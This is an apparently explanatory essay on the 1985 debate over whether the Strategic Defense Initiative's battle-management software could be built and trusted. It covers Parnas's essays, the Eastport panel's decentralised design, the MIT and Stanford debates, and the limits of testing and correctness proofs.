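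Other machines have separate states with nothing in between, like a light switch. The mathematics of continuous functions doesn't help with these, but if there are few enough states, someone can test them all. A box with ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings, which a technician could try in a day. Computer hardware has far too many states for that, but manufacturers build it from many copies of the same small circuits. They can test one small circuit completely and rely on its copies to behave the same way.

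A large program has an enormous number of states and very little repetition, so testing it at two points doesn't prove that it works at the points between them. A tracking program might work perfectly with 10 objects and with 999, then fail at the thousandth because a programmer left room for only three digits.

Programmers had two ways to make this more manageable, and Parnas had spent much of his career on both. They could divide a program into small modules and analyse each one completely, but the modules would then interact in more ways than a person can keep in mind. They could also describe the program in mathematical logic, which can represent sudden jumps, but the resulting expressions were often harder to understand than the program itself. Parnas concluded that the gap between software and other engineering was fundamental and would "not disappear with improved technology".

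Taken alone, this essay's argument would also rule out software that people had good reason to trust. Banks, airlines and the Navy's own aircraft already depended on programs with the same defects. Parnas explained in his second essay why SDI was different.

### Six features of the battle-management software

He listed six characteristics of the software that SDI would need and drew a consequence from each.

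1. The software would have to recognise and track missiles, warheads and decoys whose behaviour nobody could know for certain before the battle. Programmers have to assume something about the targets in order to decide how to identify them, how often to read the sensors and how to filter out noise. If the Soviet Union changed its weapons on the day, those assumptions would probably leave "subtle but fatal errors".

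2. The computers, sensors and weapons would form a network, and the enemy would be attacking it. Nobody could predict which parts would still work or how well they could communicate. Parnas knew of software that could survive partial failure, but only in conditions that SDI would not meet.

3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. According to Parnas, no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive tests of that kind. Even minor changes to the software in a military aircraft meant ground tests and then flight tests that came close to battle, and faults still turned up in combat.

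4. The war would be so short that people could do little to intervene and nothing to repair the program. Armed forces normally fix software in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought software became reliable only through this kind of repair. He told Mohr that a missile attack might last only 30 minutes.

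5. The software would have strict deadlines. Programmers usually meet such deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load in advance and building a schedule for it into the program. In this case the load would depend on how many objects the enemy launched and what they were like. If the programmers planned for 10,000 objects and 15,000 arrived, some calculations would finish too late to be of use.

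6. The system would combine many kinds of sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, and different groups would keep changing them for years after deployment. Parnas expected the result to be much larger than any software anyone had attempted. In his experience, difficulty grew with size, with the number of parts that people could change separately, and with the number of connections between them.

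On the second point, he listed four conditions under which he had seen software survive the failure of some of its parts: experience shows which failures are likely, failures are rare and independent, the system has spare capacity, and it can miss a deadline without lasting harm.

An airline's reservation system can meet all four conditions. Its operators know from experience how often disks fail, and two rarely fail at once. A spare computer can take over, and customers can wait a minute while it does. In a nuclear attack, the enemy would choose which parts of the defense to destroy, probably many at the same time and in a way nobody had seen before. Nobody could be sure of having spare capacity without knowing the size of the attack. If a weapon received its orders a minute late, the missile might already have released its warheads.

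Some of the six points matter more than others. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a teaching guide based on a 1985 debate at MIT, reduces the argument to three premises: nobody can know the right specification because it depends on the enemy, nobody can test the software realistically, and nobody can repair it during the attack. Parnas said in that debate that his argument did not depend on the size of the program. This clarification helps because size estimates varied widely, and a defender of SDI could always propose a smaller program.

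During the debate, Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, cited the space shuttle as another system that needed large, complicated software. Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president could not telephone the Soviet Union and ask it to delay the war. Bowyer compares SDI with five other computer systems, including a nuclear power plant and a telephone exchange. Only SDI has every complication on his list, such as an adversary who tries to fool the system and decides when it has to start. A fighter jet, the kind of system Parnas had worked on, comes closest.

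The claim about testing met one good counterexample, which Martin Moore, a software analyst in Florida, described in Neumann's online digest, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985). Moore had written most of the central program for the system that destroys stray missiles at Cape Canaveral. Nobody could test that system fully, since a full test would mean blowing up a missile. Moore considered the risk acceptably low, even though thousands of people might die if the system failed to destroy a missile heading for a town.

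So people do sometimes reasonably trust a critical system they have never fully tried out. But Moore's system had a much easier task, because its operators knew the design of the missiles it dealt with and nobody was trying to deceive it. His example weakens the third point taken alone, but SDI would also have had the other difficulties.

### How large programs usually come to work

In the third essay, Parnas addresses why so much software works well enough to use if software is so unreliable. A teacher had once told him about teaching students to "think like a computer" by writing down what the machine should do first, then what it should do next, and so on to the end. Parnas had learned to program that way himself, and found that most professionals still worked that way.

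The method works for short programs. It becomes harder when the next step depends on something the programmer can't know in advance, such as whether a sensor has detected anything, because the programmer then has to follow two paths. If the program repeats some steps, it can reach the same point in many ways, and the programmer has to remember what each stored number means in each case. Eventually the programmer forgets something. Correcting the mistake may cause another, because the correction also depends on remembering everything.

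The problem gets worse when the computer has to respond to several things at once, because events may occur in any order. When several computers work together, there is no single sequence of steps to follow. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle flight that could not start because events had occurred in a combination that extensive testing had missed.

Programmers manage because nobody expects a program to be right the first time. They spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they spent writing it. Companies release it once they are finding new errors at an acceptably low rate, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain. Parnas called programming "a trial and error craft". Trial and error is tolerable for a payroll program, but it can't produce a system that has to work well the first time anyone really uses it.

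### What his Navy project had taught him

Offutt gave the obvious reply, that SDI would pay for better software methods. But Parnas had helped invent the leading methods and had spent years trying them out on a real military program.

By the late 1970s, academics took it for granted that programmers should write precise specifications and divide programs into well-separated modules. Programmers working on weapons mostly did neither, because they doubted that programs written this way would be fast and small enough. In 1977 the managers of two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to build a second version of an existing Navy program with the academic methods, so that they could compare the two. They expected this to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985.

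Parnas and his colleagues had set themselves six rules. They would write down all the program's requirements before designing it, divide it into modules by information hiding, specify each module exactly, and document everything in formal notation. They would also build the program from separate processes, each with its own deadline, and follow the accepted rules for clear code. They had shown that the first four were possible for military software, but not yet that the result would be both reliable and able to run within the computer's limits on memory and speed. The methods reduced errors and the need for testing but did not eliminate either.

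He had also learned why the rules were hard to follow. People often can't decide what they want from a system until they have used something like it. A programmer who has never built a similar system will overlook some of the difficult decisions and so divide the program in the wrong places. Parnas's team had unexpected trouble even with a module meant to hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had designed such a module before. All the good methods relied on experience with similar systems, and nobody had experience of fighting off a nuclear attack from space.

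He expected only small gains from new programming languages and tools. Neither had been much of an obstacle in the Navy project. Then he gave his own verdict:

Parnas wrote, "I am not a modest man," and claimed to understand software engineering as well as anyone he knew. He said he could not build the system even if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

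This is partly an appeal to his own authority, and a defender of SDI could answer that a small team's slow project shows little about what billions of dollars might achieve. The essay's point about experience is stronger, because no amount of money could give programmers the records of earlier nuclear wars to learn from.

### Two kinds of artificial intelligence

Some people in SDIO hoped to avoid the limits of human programmers. Major Simon Worden of SDIO said that "a human programmer can't do this" and that the office would develop artificial intelligence to write the software, according to an article by the MIT researcher Herbert Lin quoted in Neumann's digest. Artificial intelligence would also have to debug it.

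Parnas replied that people used the term "artificial intelligence" for two different things. The first, which he called AI-1, was using computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. What counts as AI-1 changes over time, and in the Middle Ages it would have included arithmetic. The second, AI-2, was programming with experts' rules of thumb, as in DARPA's expert systems. A program that recognises speech by calculating probabilities is AI-1 but not AI-2, because it doesn't imitate how people say they recognise speech.

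Parnas admired some AI-1 work, but he found that the best programs were the product of ordinary good science. Researchers had studied a particular problem closely and written a program to suit it. They had no general technique that SDIO could apply to missile defence.

Parnas considered AI-2 dangerous. Experts' rules turn out to be incomplete, inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. The programmers add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones don't cover, and after enough additions nobody can predict what the program will do. DARPA valued the ease of adding rules, but Parnas thought it made such programs even less trustworthy than badly organised conventional ones, since "one never knows when the program will fail".

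His evidence for this was fairly thin. He relied on demonstrations he had examined, which handled a few obvious cases impressively and left the rest to "future researchers", and on a paper about a well-known expert system for configuring VAX computers. The paper described the system as a nightmare to maintain. He believed a conventional program could do the job better, but he did not show one.

Parnas had a better argument, which did not depend on the quality of expert systems. Programmers build an expert system by writing down the rules a human expert uses. No such expert existed for this task, because nobody had ever had to reliably pick out the warheads among thousands of objects coasting through space.

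### Programs that write or check programs

The sixth essay is about automatic programming, in which a person states what a program should do and a computer writes it. Parnas had heard this promised throughout his career. The oldest paper he knew on the subject dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. In it, Saul Gorn proposed a machine that would punch the right holes when a programmer typed a short code. Later, people used the term for languages such as FORTRAN, which let programmers write something closer to algebra. Each time, "automatic programming" meant programming in a more convenient language than the one then in use.

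These languages had helped because they left programmers fewer details to get wrong. To go much further, a person would have to state only the desired result and leave the computer to find the steps. Parnas expected programs produced this way to be too slow for a system with strict deadlines. He had also found that people make mistakes describing results, just as they do describing steps. The more basic problem for SDI was that somebody would still have to tell the computer how a warhead differs from a decoy, and nobody had reliable information about that.

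Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Parnas accepted that this was possible in principle, because programs and specifications are both mathematical objects. But researchers who worked on such proofs considered a 500-line program large, and the verified programs he had seen were much shorter. Those programs performed neat mathematical tasks and avoided features that practical programs need. He had never seen a proof for anything like a model of the earth's gravity, which would be a small part of the SDI software.

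He also doubted that anyone could rely on a very long proof. Mathematicians sometimes publish proofs with mistakes, and readers find them when the proofs are short and interesting enough to read carefully. A proof about SDI would be huge, and probably only its author would read it. It would also have to hold when some of the system's equipment had been destroyed. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions.

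Better tools could weaken most of these objections, which were about the state of the art in 1985, but not the objection about specifications. Suppose that a specification requires the software to ignore every object below a certain temperature, and someone proves that the program does so. If the Soviet Union then cools its warheads below that temperature, the program will let them all through even though the proof is correct.

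Several of Parnas's former colleagues agreed with him about the methods. Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, spent 13 August with the panel at its invitation and described the visit in Neumann's digest. The members accepted that existing techniques could not produce the software that an earlier Pentagon study had described, and that AI, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem. They hoped to change the problem into a solvable one.

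### Who judged the research

Parnas wrote the last essay because people kept telling him they knew the software was impossible but wanted SDI to continue, since it might pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to take money the public was spending in the hope of a missile shield. He said he was no expert on moral questions and did not answer the question.

He did feel qualified to say whether the money would be well spent. In nearly 20 years of Pentagon funding, he had watched the Navy spend millions on a computer with no technical merit, and had seen expensive reports go straight onto shelves. In his view, applied research needs judges who have either done successful research or built real systems. Most such people at the Pentagon worked in its laboratories, and their managers could not spare them to read proposals. The officials who made the decisions, whom he called "technocrats",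 were often failed researchers, failed system builders, or people who had gone into administration straight from university. Most were honest and worked hard, but they could not judge the proposals, so they asked people they happened to know.

Parnas made the same complaint about the panel he had left. None of its members had built battle-management software, none was an expert on calculating trajectories or recognising patterns, and all of them "stand to profit from continuation of the program".

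That last charge gives a reason to be careful about the panel's optimism, and Parnas had given up the same fee. But it is not evidence about whether the software would work, since people with an interest in a project may still be right about it. Horning had a kinder impression of the members, who he said were neither charlatans nor fools, but he confirmed part of the criticism. He said they realised that they lacked the expertise to solve the problem or even to direct others in solving it. He also told them that a sudden, large influx of money would slow software research at first, because the best researchers would have to stop their research to administer the money.

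### What Parnas did and did not claim

Newspapers often reported Parnas as saying that nobody could write the program. John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to claims of this kind in August 1985. He wrote that no accepted principle of computer science allowed anyone to conclude that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. He suspected that the critics were exaggerating their authority because they opposed SDI for other reasons.

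In a message reprinted in Neumann's digest, Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticised something he had not read. Parnas was defending the "much weaker and safer position" that, although the programmers might write a program that worked perfectly, nobody could know beforehand that it met its specification or that the specification was the right one. He had written in the essays that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

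Parnas could distrust the SDI software without proving that it would fail, just as a person can refuse to jump with a new type of parachute that nobody has ever opened, even though it may open perfectly. In the MIT debate, he described the confidence he had in mind as roughly what people feel when they turn the key and expect their car to start. He was not asking for certainty or for a program without errors.

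Parnas sometimes went further than saying that the software could not be trusted. He told the Los Angeles Times that he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing, and said, "I don't believe anybody is going to build this thing." The introduction to his essays refers to computer scientists who believe that such systems "cannot be built". These are forecasts based on long experience, and his arguments support them less firmly than the weaker claim about trust. McCarthy's confusion of the two claims was therefore partly excusable.

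The weaker claim was enough for Parnas's purpose because Reagan had promised to end the fear of nuclear weapons, a goal Parnas (1986) called "laudable" in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*. To reach that goal, the United States would have to stop relying on the threat of retaliation, and no sensible government would do that for a shield it did not trust. Both the United States and the Soviet Union would keep their missiles, and people would be as afraid as before.

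This step applies only to a shield meant to replace retaliation. A more modest shield could deter an attack without much American confidence in the software, because a Soviet general can't be confident that it will fail. Some panel members already thought this way when Horning visited. He had assumed that the system would have to be extremely reliable, but they saw reliability as a requirement they could relax to make the problem easier. One suggestion was that the system did not have to work at all, so long as it was a credible deterrent. The panel, by then known as the Eastport Study Group (1986), later reported that the software was within reach.

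## The case that the SDI software could be built

The panel that Parnas left, the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired it, and its members included Charles Seitz and Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist who had once been Parnas's student. Its report that December, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), called battle management and its communications the "paramount strategic defense problem". The report concluded that technology the United States could develop "within the next several years" would be good enough for the battle-management software, but only if engineers designed the whole defence around what programmers could write and test.

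### The designs the panel rejected

The designs that SDIO had in 1985 did not meet this condition. They derived from an earlier government study, chaired by James Fletcher, which had described an idealised defence in which every sensor and weapon had all the information it might need, drawn from a shared file that tracked every object in the attack. Fletcher's group warned readers not to use this model as a design manual. It also warned against choosing the weapons first and adding the software afterwards.

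SDIO then paid for ten contractor studies. The contractors whose work the panel reviewed had followed the model closely, picked their sensors and weapons, and treated battle management as an extra that would take less than five percent of the budget. The panel accepted that most of these designs had enough weapons in the right places, but it did not consider them feasible, because they needed software that was too sophisticated and nobody could test them adequately. The panel wrote that "excessively complex software can not be produced at any cost."

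Here the panel conceded a great deal to Parnas, who had resigned from it. It reached nearly the same verdict as he did on the designs then under consideration. It also agreed with him that any program of this size would contain errors, and that nobody could test the full system without a war. It told SDIO not to expect a "magic bullet" from any single software technology, and it thanked Parnas by name in the report's overview.

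They disagreed about whether a better design existed. The panel was firmly convinced that one did, but it had not produced one, and it wrote that much work remained before anyone could choose a design. Its finding that the software could be built was therefore a prediction about a system nobody had yet designed.

### Platforms that fight alone

The panel wanted a design in which a central computer would not have to direct each weapon, just as an army's commander-in-chief does not direct each soldier. It disagreed with the view, published that September in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that a missile defence would have to respond as "a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond.

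The parts of the system are easier to coordinate because missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals. The farther apart two parts are, the more time they have to coordinate. A few satellites flying close together above a launch area might exchange detailed measurements every hundredth of a second to work out where each missile is. A satellite on the other side of the world has no immediate use for those measurements, since its weapons reach only about 2,000 kilometres. The local group can send a short summary to a higher level of command, which combines the summaries from many groups and perhaps updates its picture once a second.

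The panel contrasted this with a bank, whose computers have to record every transaction in a consistent order because losing even a small one makes the accounts wrong. A missile defence can tolerate some data loss. If a nearby nuclear explosion wipes a satellite's memory, the satellite can rebuild its picture from new sensor readings while the others continue the defence.

Loose coordination wastes ammunition because two platforms will sometimes shoot at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, the waste in the boost phase was about 20 percent, so a defence that needed 1,000 perfectly coordinated shots would need about 1,200 if each platform chose its own targets. The extra shots could be expensive in orbit. If the weapons cost a hypothetical $200 billion and the cost rose with the number of shots, they would add $40 billion. The panel expected designers to try to save that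 money with cleverer software and told SDIO to resist, because the country might end up with a cheaper system that "simply does not work".

In return, SDIO would get a system it could test. American planners trusted their nuclear missiles even though the country had never fired them all at once. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 percent of them to work in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The panel wanted people to be able to reason about the shield in the same way, by testing one platform or a small group and inferring how hundreds would perform.

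The panel made exceptions. Satellites would still have to combine their measurements within a small area, and the authority to fire would stay at the top. In midcourse, computers would also have to predict where the warheads were heading and make sure that no area's last line of defence faced too many of them. The panel thought this could substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through. It admitted that this software would be difficult to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on simulation. The inference from one platform to the whole therefore did not cover midcourse coordination, which the panel considered too valuable to leave out.

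### The debates at MIT and Stanford

Seitz was noncommittal when Parnas's resignation became news in July. He told the Los Angeles Times that there were "interesting problems, difficult problems, and programming is one of them." By the autumn he was defending the panel's position in public.

CPSR's Boston chapter held a debate at MIT that autumn under the title "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Parnas spoke against, along with Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT professor who had written a well-known book on the limits of what computers should do. Seitz and Cohen spoke in favour. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, opened by describing an attack, and some of the audience laughed when he mentioned that planners wanted "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Bowyer explains that the two adjectives conflict because keeping copies of a record identical across many computers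 takes time, and the defence would have very little. But Seitz and Cohen's panel had also rejected such a database, so the objection applied to the Fletcher model and not to their case.

According to Bowyer's summary of the speeches in *Video Review*, Parnas held that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Weizenbaum argued that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications were unknowable in advance. Seitz answered that feasibility depended mainly on the choice of architecture. He outlined a hierarchy like a chain of command, in which programmers could build and test each module separately. Cohen suggested that the software's great size might even be turned into an asset. The speakers then replied to one another, and the audience asked questions. Jacky, who attended the event and reported on it for the CPSR newsletter, recalls that the national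 press covered it.

Bowyer thinks Parnas had the stronger argument. In his simplified version, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system, and Seitz replied that it could be built. That may be fair to the speeches, but it understates the panel's case, because testing was one of its main reasons for wanting independent platforms. Seitz's argument was weakest on specifications, since engineers can test every module in a hierarchy without discovering that they specified the wrong thing for all of them to detect.

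Lipton went further than his colleagues in a second debate, at Stanford on 19 December. Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) published notes on the debate by Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member, who warned that they might be biased. Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher model and proposed having no battle-management system. Each platform would carry its own sensors, weapons and computer. Platforms might advise one another, but none would depend on the advice. Different companies would write the software, and Lipton said the KGB could write some of it.

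Parnas replied that a fleet of platforms is still a system, whatever its designers call it, and somebody has to deal with it as one. He also thought the task so hard that the platforms would have to pool all their information. The panel had found that platforms choosing targets in the boost phase without coordination would need only about 20 percent more shots. Parnas and the panel could both have been right, because a rocket's exhaust is easy to see in the boost phase, and pooling information would probably matter more in midcourse, when the sensors have to tell warheads from decoys.

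Lipton's favourite example was the American banking system, which worked reasonably well although nobody had ever tested it as a whole. Parnas answered with a story about a $38,000 cheque that carried one bank's magnetic code and another bank's name and address. The cheque went back and forth between the two banks for a long time, and by the time people noticed, the money was gone. Lipton agreed, but said that the banking system as a whole had not collapsed.

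That is a good reply if a missile defence can tolerate a few failures, as a bank can tolerate losing a few cheques. But an enemy would want the whole defence to fail at once, whereas the swindler wanted $38,000 and had no reason to bring down every bank.

### Ten warheads or five hundred

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on this. In the earlier attack of 10,000 warheads, each of three independent layers of defence stops 90 percent of the warheads that reach it, so ten get through.

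If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared software fault disables all three layers, then there is a 95 percent chance that ten warheads arrive and a 5 percent chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number of arriving warheads is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10,000, or about 510.

| Each layer stops | Chance of a shared fault | Expected warheads getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 10 |
| 90% | 5% | 510 |
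| 99% | 5% | 500 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 260 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 20 |

Nearly all of the 510 comes from the shared fault. Cutting every layer's leakage to a tenth barely changes the total, while halving the chance of the fault nearly halves it. SDIO would have to get that chance down to about one in a thousand for the fault to add as little to the total as ordinary leakage does. It would also have to know that it had succeeded, and it could not learn this by testing the layers one at a time, because each layer could stop 90 percent in every test and still contain the fault.

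Parnas argued at Stanford that the case for layers works only if the layers are statistically independent, and that nobody had proved they would be. He thought they probably would not be, just as he had doubted that SDI could meet his conditions for surviving partial failure.

The layers or platforms might share a programming mistake, so the panel proposed buying software from several vendors. If different companies wrote the software for different platforms, they would be unlikely to make the same error, and an error in one company's program would disable only that company's platforms. This is better than ordinary redundancy, in which every copy of a program has the same faults. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's 1990 master's thesis, Parnas had told the Senate that spare parts protect against components that fail independently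 but not against a flaw in the design.

The platforms would also share an enemy. Martin Moore, the analyst who had worked on the Cape Canaveral destruct system, took this up after Herbert Lin complained that his earlier calculations had assumed independent failures. In *RISKS-1.10* (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985), an issue of Neumann's digest, Moore imagined that the Soviet Union had found a new way to hide its missiles from detection. The trick might be unlikely to fool any given platform, but if it fooled one it would probably fool others. He worked out what would happen to a fleet of 100:

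- If a trick that fools one platform has a 70 percent chance of fooling each of the others, about 30 platforms still respond correctly.
- If the chance is 95 percent, the odds that even ten respond are less than 3 in 100.
- If the chance is 99 percent, the odds that even five respond are about 1 in 300.

Moore admitted that he had no idea how common such coupled failures would be compared with independent ones. Engineers can estimate how often an electrical part will burn out, but not how often a system will fail because of a trick nobody has thought of yet.

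Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who consulted for the Pentagon, described one such trick at Stanford. The Soviet Union could fire its many old rockets as decoys alongside the real missiles. It could make the real missiles stagger in flight to resemble the decoys, and put real warheads on a few of the old rockets so that the defence could not safely ignore them. Loose coordination protects well against programming errors but much less well against deception, because even if five companies wrote five completely different programs, all five would have to find a difference that the Soviet Union had worked hard to remove.

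### Thousands of small interceptors

By 1989 SDIO was studying Brilliant Pebbles, an extreme version of the decentralised idea. It would put thousands of small, cheap interceptors into orbit, each with its own sensors and a powerful computer, to destroy missiles by crashing into them. The Heritage Foundation used this design to argue that the critics had attacked the wrong system. They had imagined one enormous program, estimated at up to 100 million lines of code. Brilliant Pebbles might need only 700,000, with 100,000 to 200,000 of those running on the interceptors.

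The foundation pointed out that the armed forces already ran far larger programs. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system used about 16 million lines of code, and the computers at the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre used more than 46 million. In SDIO's Delta 180 experiment in September 1986, software tracked a rocket in space and steered an interceptor into it. Programmers wrote about a million lines in six months, and the software worked perfectly the first time.

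These comparisons are a good answer to the claim that the program would be too big to write, but Parnas had said his argument did not depend on size. The foundation was also wrong to suggest that the critics in general had overlooked decentralisation. Parnas had told the Senate in December 1985 that his criticisms also covered decentralised designs, as Gordon reported at the time. Delta 180 was impressive engineering, but SDIO had arranged both the target and the interceptor, and nobody was trying to fool the software.

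The Eastport panel had wanted platforms from different vendors so that they would not share mistakes. The thousands of cheap interceptors in Brilliant Pebbles would presumably run copies of the same program, so they would all share any mistake in it. Their failures would be less independent than those in Lipton's fleet, but that might well be worth it because the program would be much shorter and easier to check.

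The foundation also accused the critics of a double standard. It argued that since nobody demanded a full-scale test of the country's nuclear missiles, nobody should demand one of the shield. But a retaliatory strike can still serve its purpose with a failure rate that would be far too high for a shield. If the United States fires 1,000 missiles in retaliation and 20 percent fail, 800 still arrive, and the threat is about as frightening as before. If a shield fails against 20 percent of 10,000 warheads, 2,000 get through, which is good reason to hold a shield meant to protect cities to a higher standard.

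### How good is good enough

Many defenders of SDI did not expect it to protect every city, and argued mainly that a defence could be useful without being perfect. Frederick Brooks, whose *The Mythical Man-Month* was among the most widely read books on managing software projects, saw no reason why existing software engineering could not produce what SDI required. He asked, "How good is good enough?" According to Adams, Parnas replied that nobody could call the system good enough without first being very sure how good it was.

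At MIT, the two sides quoted different parts of Reagan's speech. Parnas took his requirement from the call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Seitz preferred the passage in which Reagan ordered research "to begin to eliminate the threat" from nuclear missiles, which a system can begin to do by stopping some of them. The Eastport Study Group did not expect any system deployed in the 1990s to be nearly perfect, but thought early systems would help by making Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. It thought a later system, after 2000, might let the United States stop relying on retaliation alone.

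John McCarthy wrote in the same digest issue as Moore that complete protection would be great and partial protection would be good. He believed that programmers could write and verify the software if the physics allowed a good defence, though the work would be quite difficult and "won't be done by people who are against the whole project."

Whether the defense in the layered example is good enough depends on its goal. It fails Reagan's standard even without a shared fault, because ten nuclear explosions could destroy ten cities. The more modest goal is to deter a Soviet surprise attack on America's missiles. A Soviet general planning one would face a 95 percent chance that only ten of his 10,000 warheads would arrive, followed by American retaliation. The 5 percent risk of total failure hardly matters for this purpose, because only a reckless general would start a war in the hope that the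 American software would fail.

That holds for faults that occur at random. But if the general's engineers have found a trick like Garwin's and are sure it will work, he does not face 95 percent odds. The Americans might still believe in their 5 percent, because he would not tell them about the trick. The modest goal therefore makes programming errors much easier to tolerate, but it helps less against deception.

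Parnas also thought an untrustworthy shield would do harm. The Soviet Union could not rely on it to fail, so it would have to plan as though it worked, and he expected the resulting decisions, most obviously to build more missiles, to be bad for the United States. He therefore expected Soviet uncertainty about the shield to feed the arms race, whereas the defenders expected the same uncertainty to prevent an attack.

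Major Simon Worden of SDIO answered at Stanford with an argument about cost. According to his figures in Arms-Discussion Digest, a deployed warhead cost $20 million to $30 million, and rockets that burned out faster, to escape the boost-phase weapons, would raise that to about $100 million. SDIO believed that defence could have a cost advantage of about ten to one, in which case the Soviet Union would ruin itself trying to overwhelm the system and might prefer to negotiate. SDIO's own advisers had just told it that nobody yet knew how to design the system whose cost it was estimating.

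## What testing and proof can show before a war

Parnas and the Eastport panel agreed that nobody could test the whole shield without a nuclear war, but they disagreed about what could replace that test. The panel relied on simulations and tests of individual platforms, and SDIO was also funding research on mathematical proofs that programs are correct. CPSR's Brian Cantwell Smith explained why a proof could not establish that the shield would work.

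### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who conferred about the report doubted it because the system was new, there was no particular crisis, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

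Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this story. He wrote the paper for a congress of physicians against nuclear war, which began in Budapest on 28 June. He concluded that the false alarm would probably have happened even if somebody had proved the warning program correct.

A proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. In Smith's example, the specification for a milk round might be one delivery to each store by the shortest route. The program would be the driver's step-by-step directions, such as to go four blocks north, turn right and stop at the grocery on the corner.

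Like Parnas, Smith pointed out that the specification itself may be wrong. Suppose you want a program that splits a number into two factors, and you specify that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. You write the program, prove that it meets the specification, and try it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It produces 1 and 14. The proof was valid, since 1 × 14 is 14, but the specification didn't rule out 1. You add that condition and prove the new version correct, but it produces −1 and −14, which also meet the new specification.

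Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop calling such a result "correctness", a usage he considered "somewhere between misleading and immoral", and to call it "relative consistency". He still thought the proofs were useful, because writing one forces programmers to state their assumptions and often exposes mistakes.

A mistake in a program's model of the world is much harder to find than the factoring mistake, which is easy to notice because you know what answer you wanted. Every program depends on a simplified model, and Smith illustrated this with traffic lights. Many lights detect waiting cars with metal detectors under the road, which cause trouble for cyclists because a bicycle contains too little iron. He once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got its green light, because the system was designed on the assumption that vehicles cross faster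 than a tractor can.

Programmers base the specification and the program on the same model, so a proof that the two agree cannot reveal what the model leaves out. If the model behind the Thule system included missiles but not the moon, a program that reported the moon as missiles could still have met its specification.

Smith argued that nobody can list everything that matters, even for a refrigerator, although better designers might have remembered the moon. A contract might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, less than 200 watts of power and half a cubic metre of space. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a machine that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. The buyer could also complain that a good refrigerator gets too warm when he runs a toaster inside it. People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill in the gaps with common sense,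 which programs lacked.

This argument applies equally to the programs that help land airliners, which people reasonably trust, so by itself it doesn't count against SDI in particular. Smith explained that people come to trust such programs after they have worked for a long time in actual use, with some failures along the way. The Star Wars program would never, "God willing", get that kind of test. His argument shows that a proof can't replace experience, but it doesn't establish how much experience people need.

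Some defenders of the SDI software accepted this limit on proof. Frederick Brooks wrote that even "perfect program verification can only establish that a program meets its specification". He thought the hardest part of the work was getting the specification right.

### How many trials it takes

Nobody can test a program on every case it might have to handle. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress, gives the example in *SDI* (1988) of a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. Checking every possible sum at one per second would take about 1.3 billion years. Testers therefore have to choose a sample and decide what they can infer from a run of successes.

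Reliability engineers have a standard formula for this. Suppose a system has a chance p of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If that number is very small, then a system as bad as this would almost certainly have failed at least once, so a clean record is good evidence that the real system is better. To claim with confidence C that the chance of failure is at most p, the tester needs

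n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

trials without a failure, rounded up to a whole number. For a confidence of 95 percent, this gives:

| Claim about the chance of failure per use | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most 50% | 5 |
| At most 10% | 29 |
| At most 1% | 299 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 |

SDI would get no full-scale trials, and with n = 0 the formula gives zero confidence in each of these claims. Testing even the weakest claim, that the shield would work at least half the time, would take five rehearsals of a full nuclear attack. When the Army tested Safeguard, its missile defence of the 1970s, it fired one or two missiles at a time. Parnas and Smith argued the point without this arithmetic, which shows how far SDI was from meeting the ordinary standard.

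The formula ignores what engineers know about how the system was built and how its parts performed in tests, which is a fair objection to using it alone. With that knowledge, they may reasonably need fewer full trials than the formula requires. But the formula is also too favourable to SDI, because it depends on two assumptions that a missile defence would have trouble meeting.

Counting 299 test flights as 299 trials assumes that they are independent. If the Army flies the same rocket with the same decoys each time, it learns a great deal about that rocket, but as evidence about other kinds of attack, the flights are closer to one trial than to 299.

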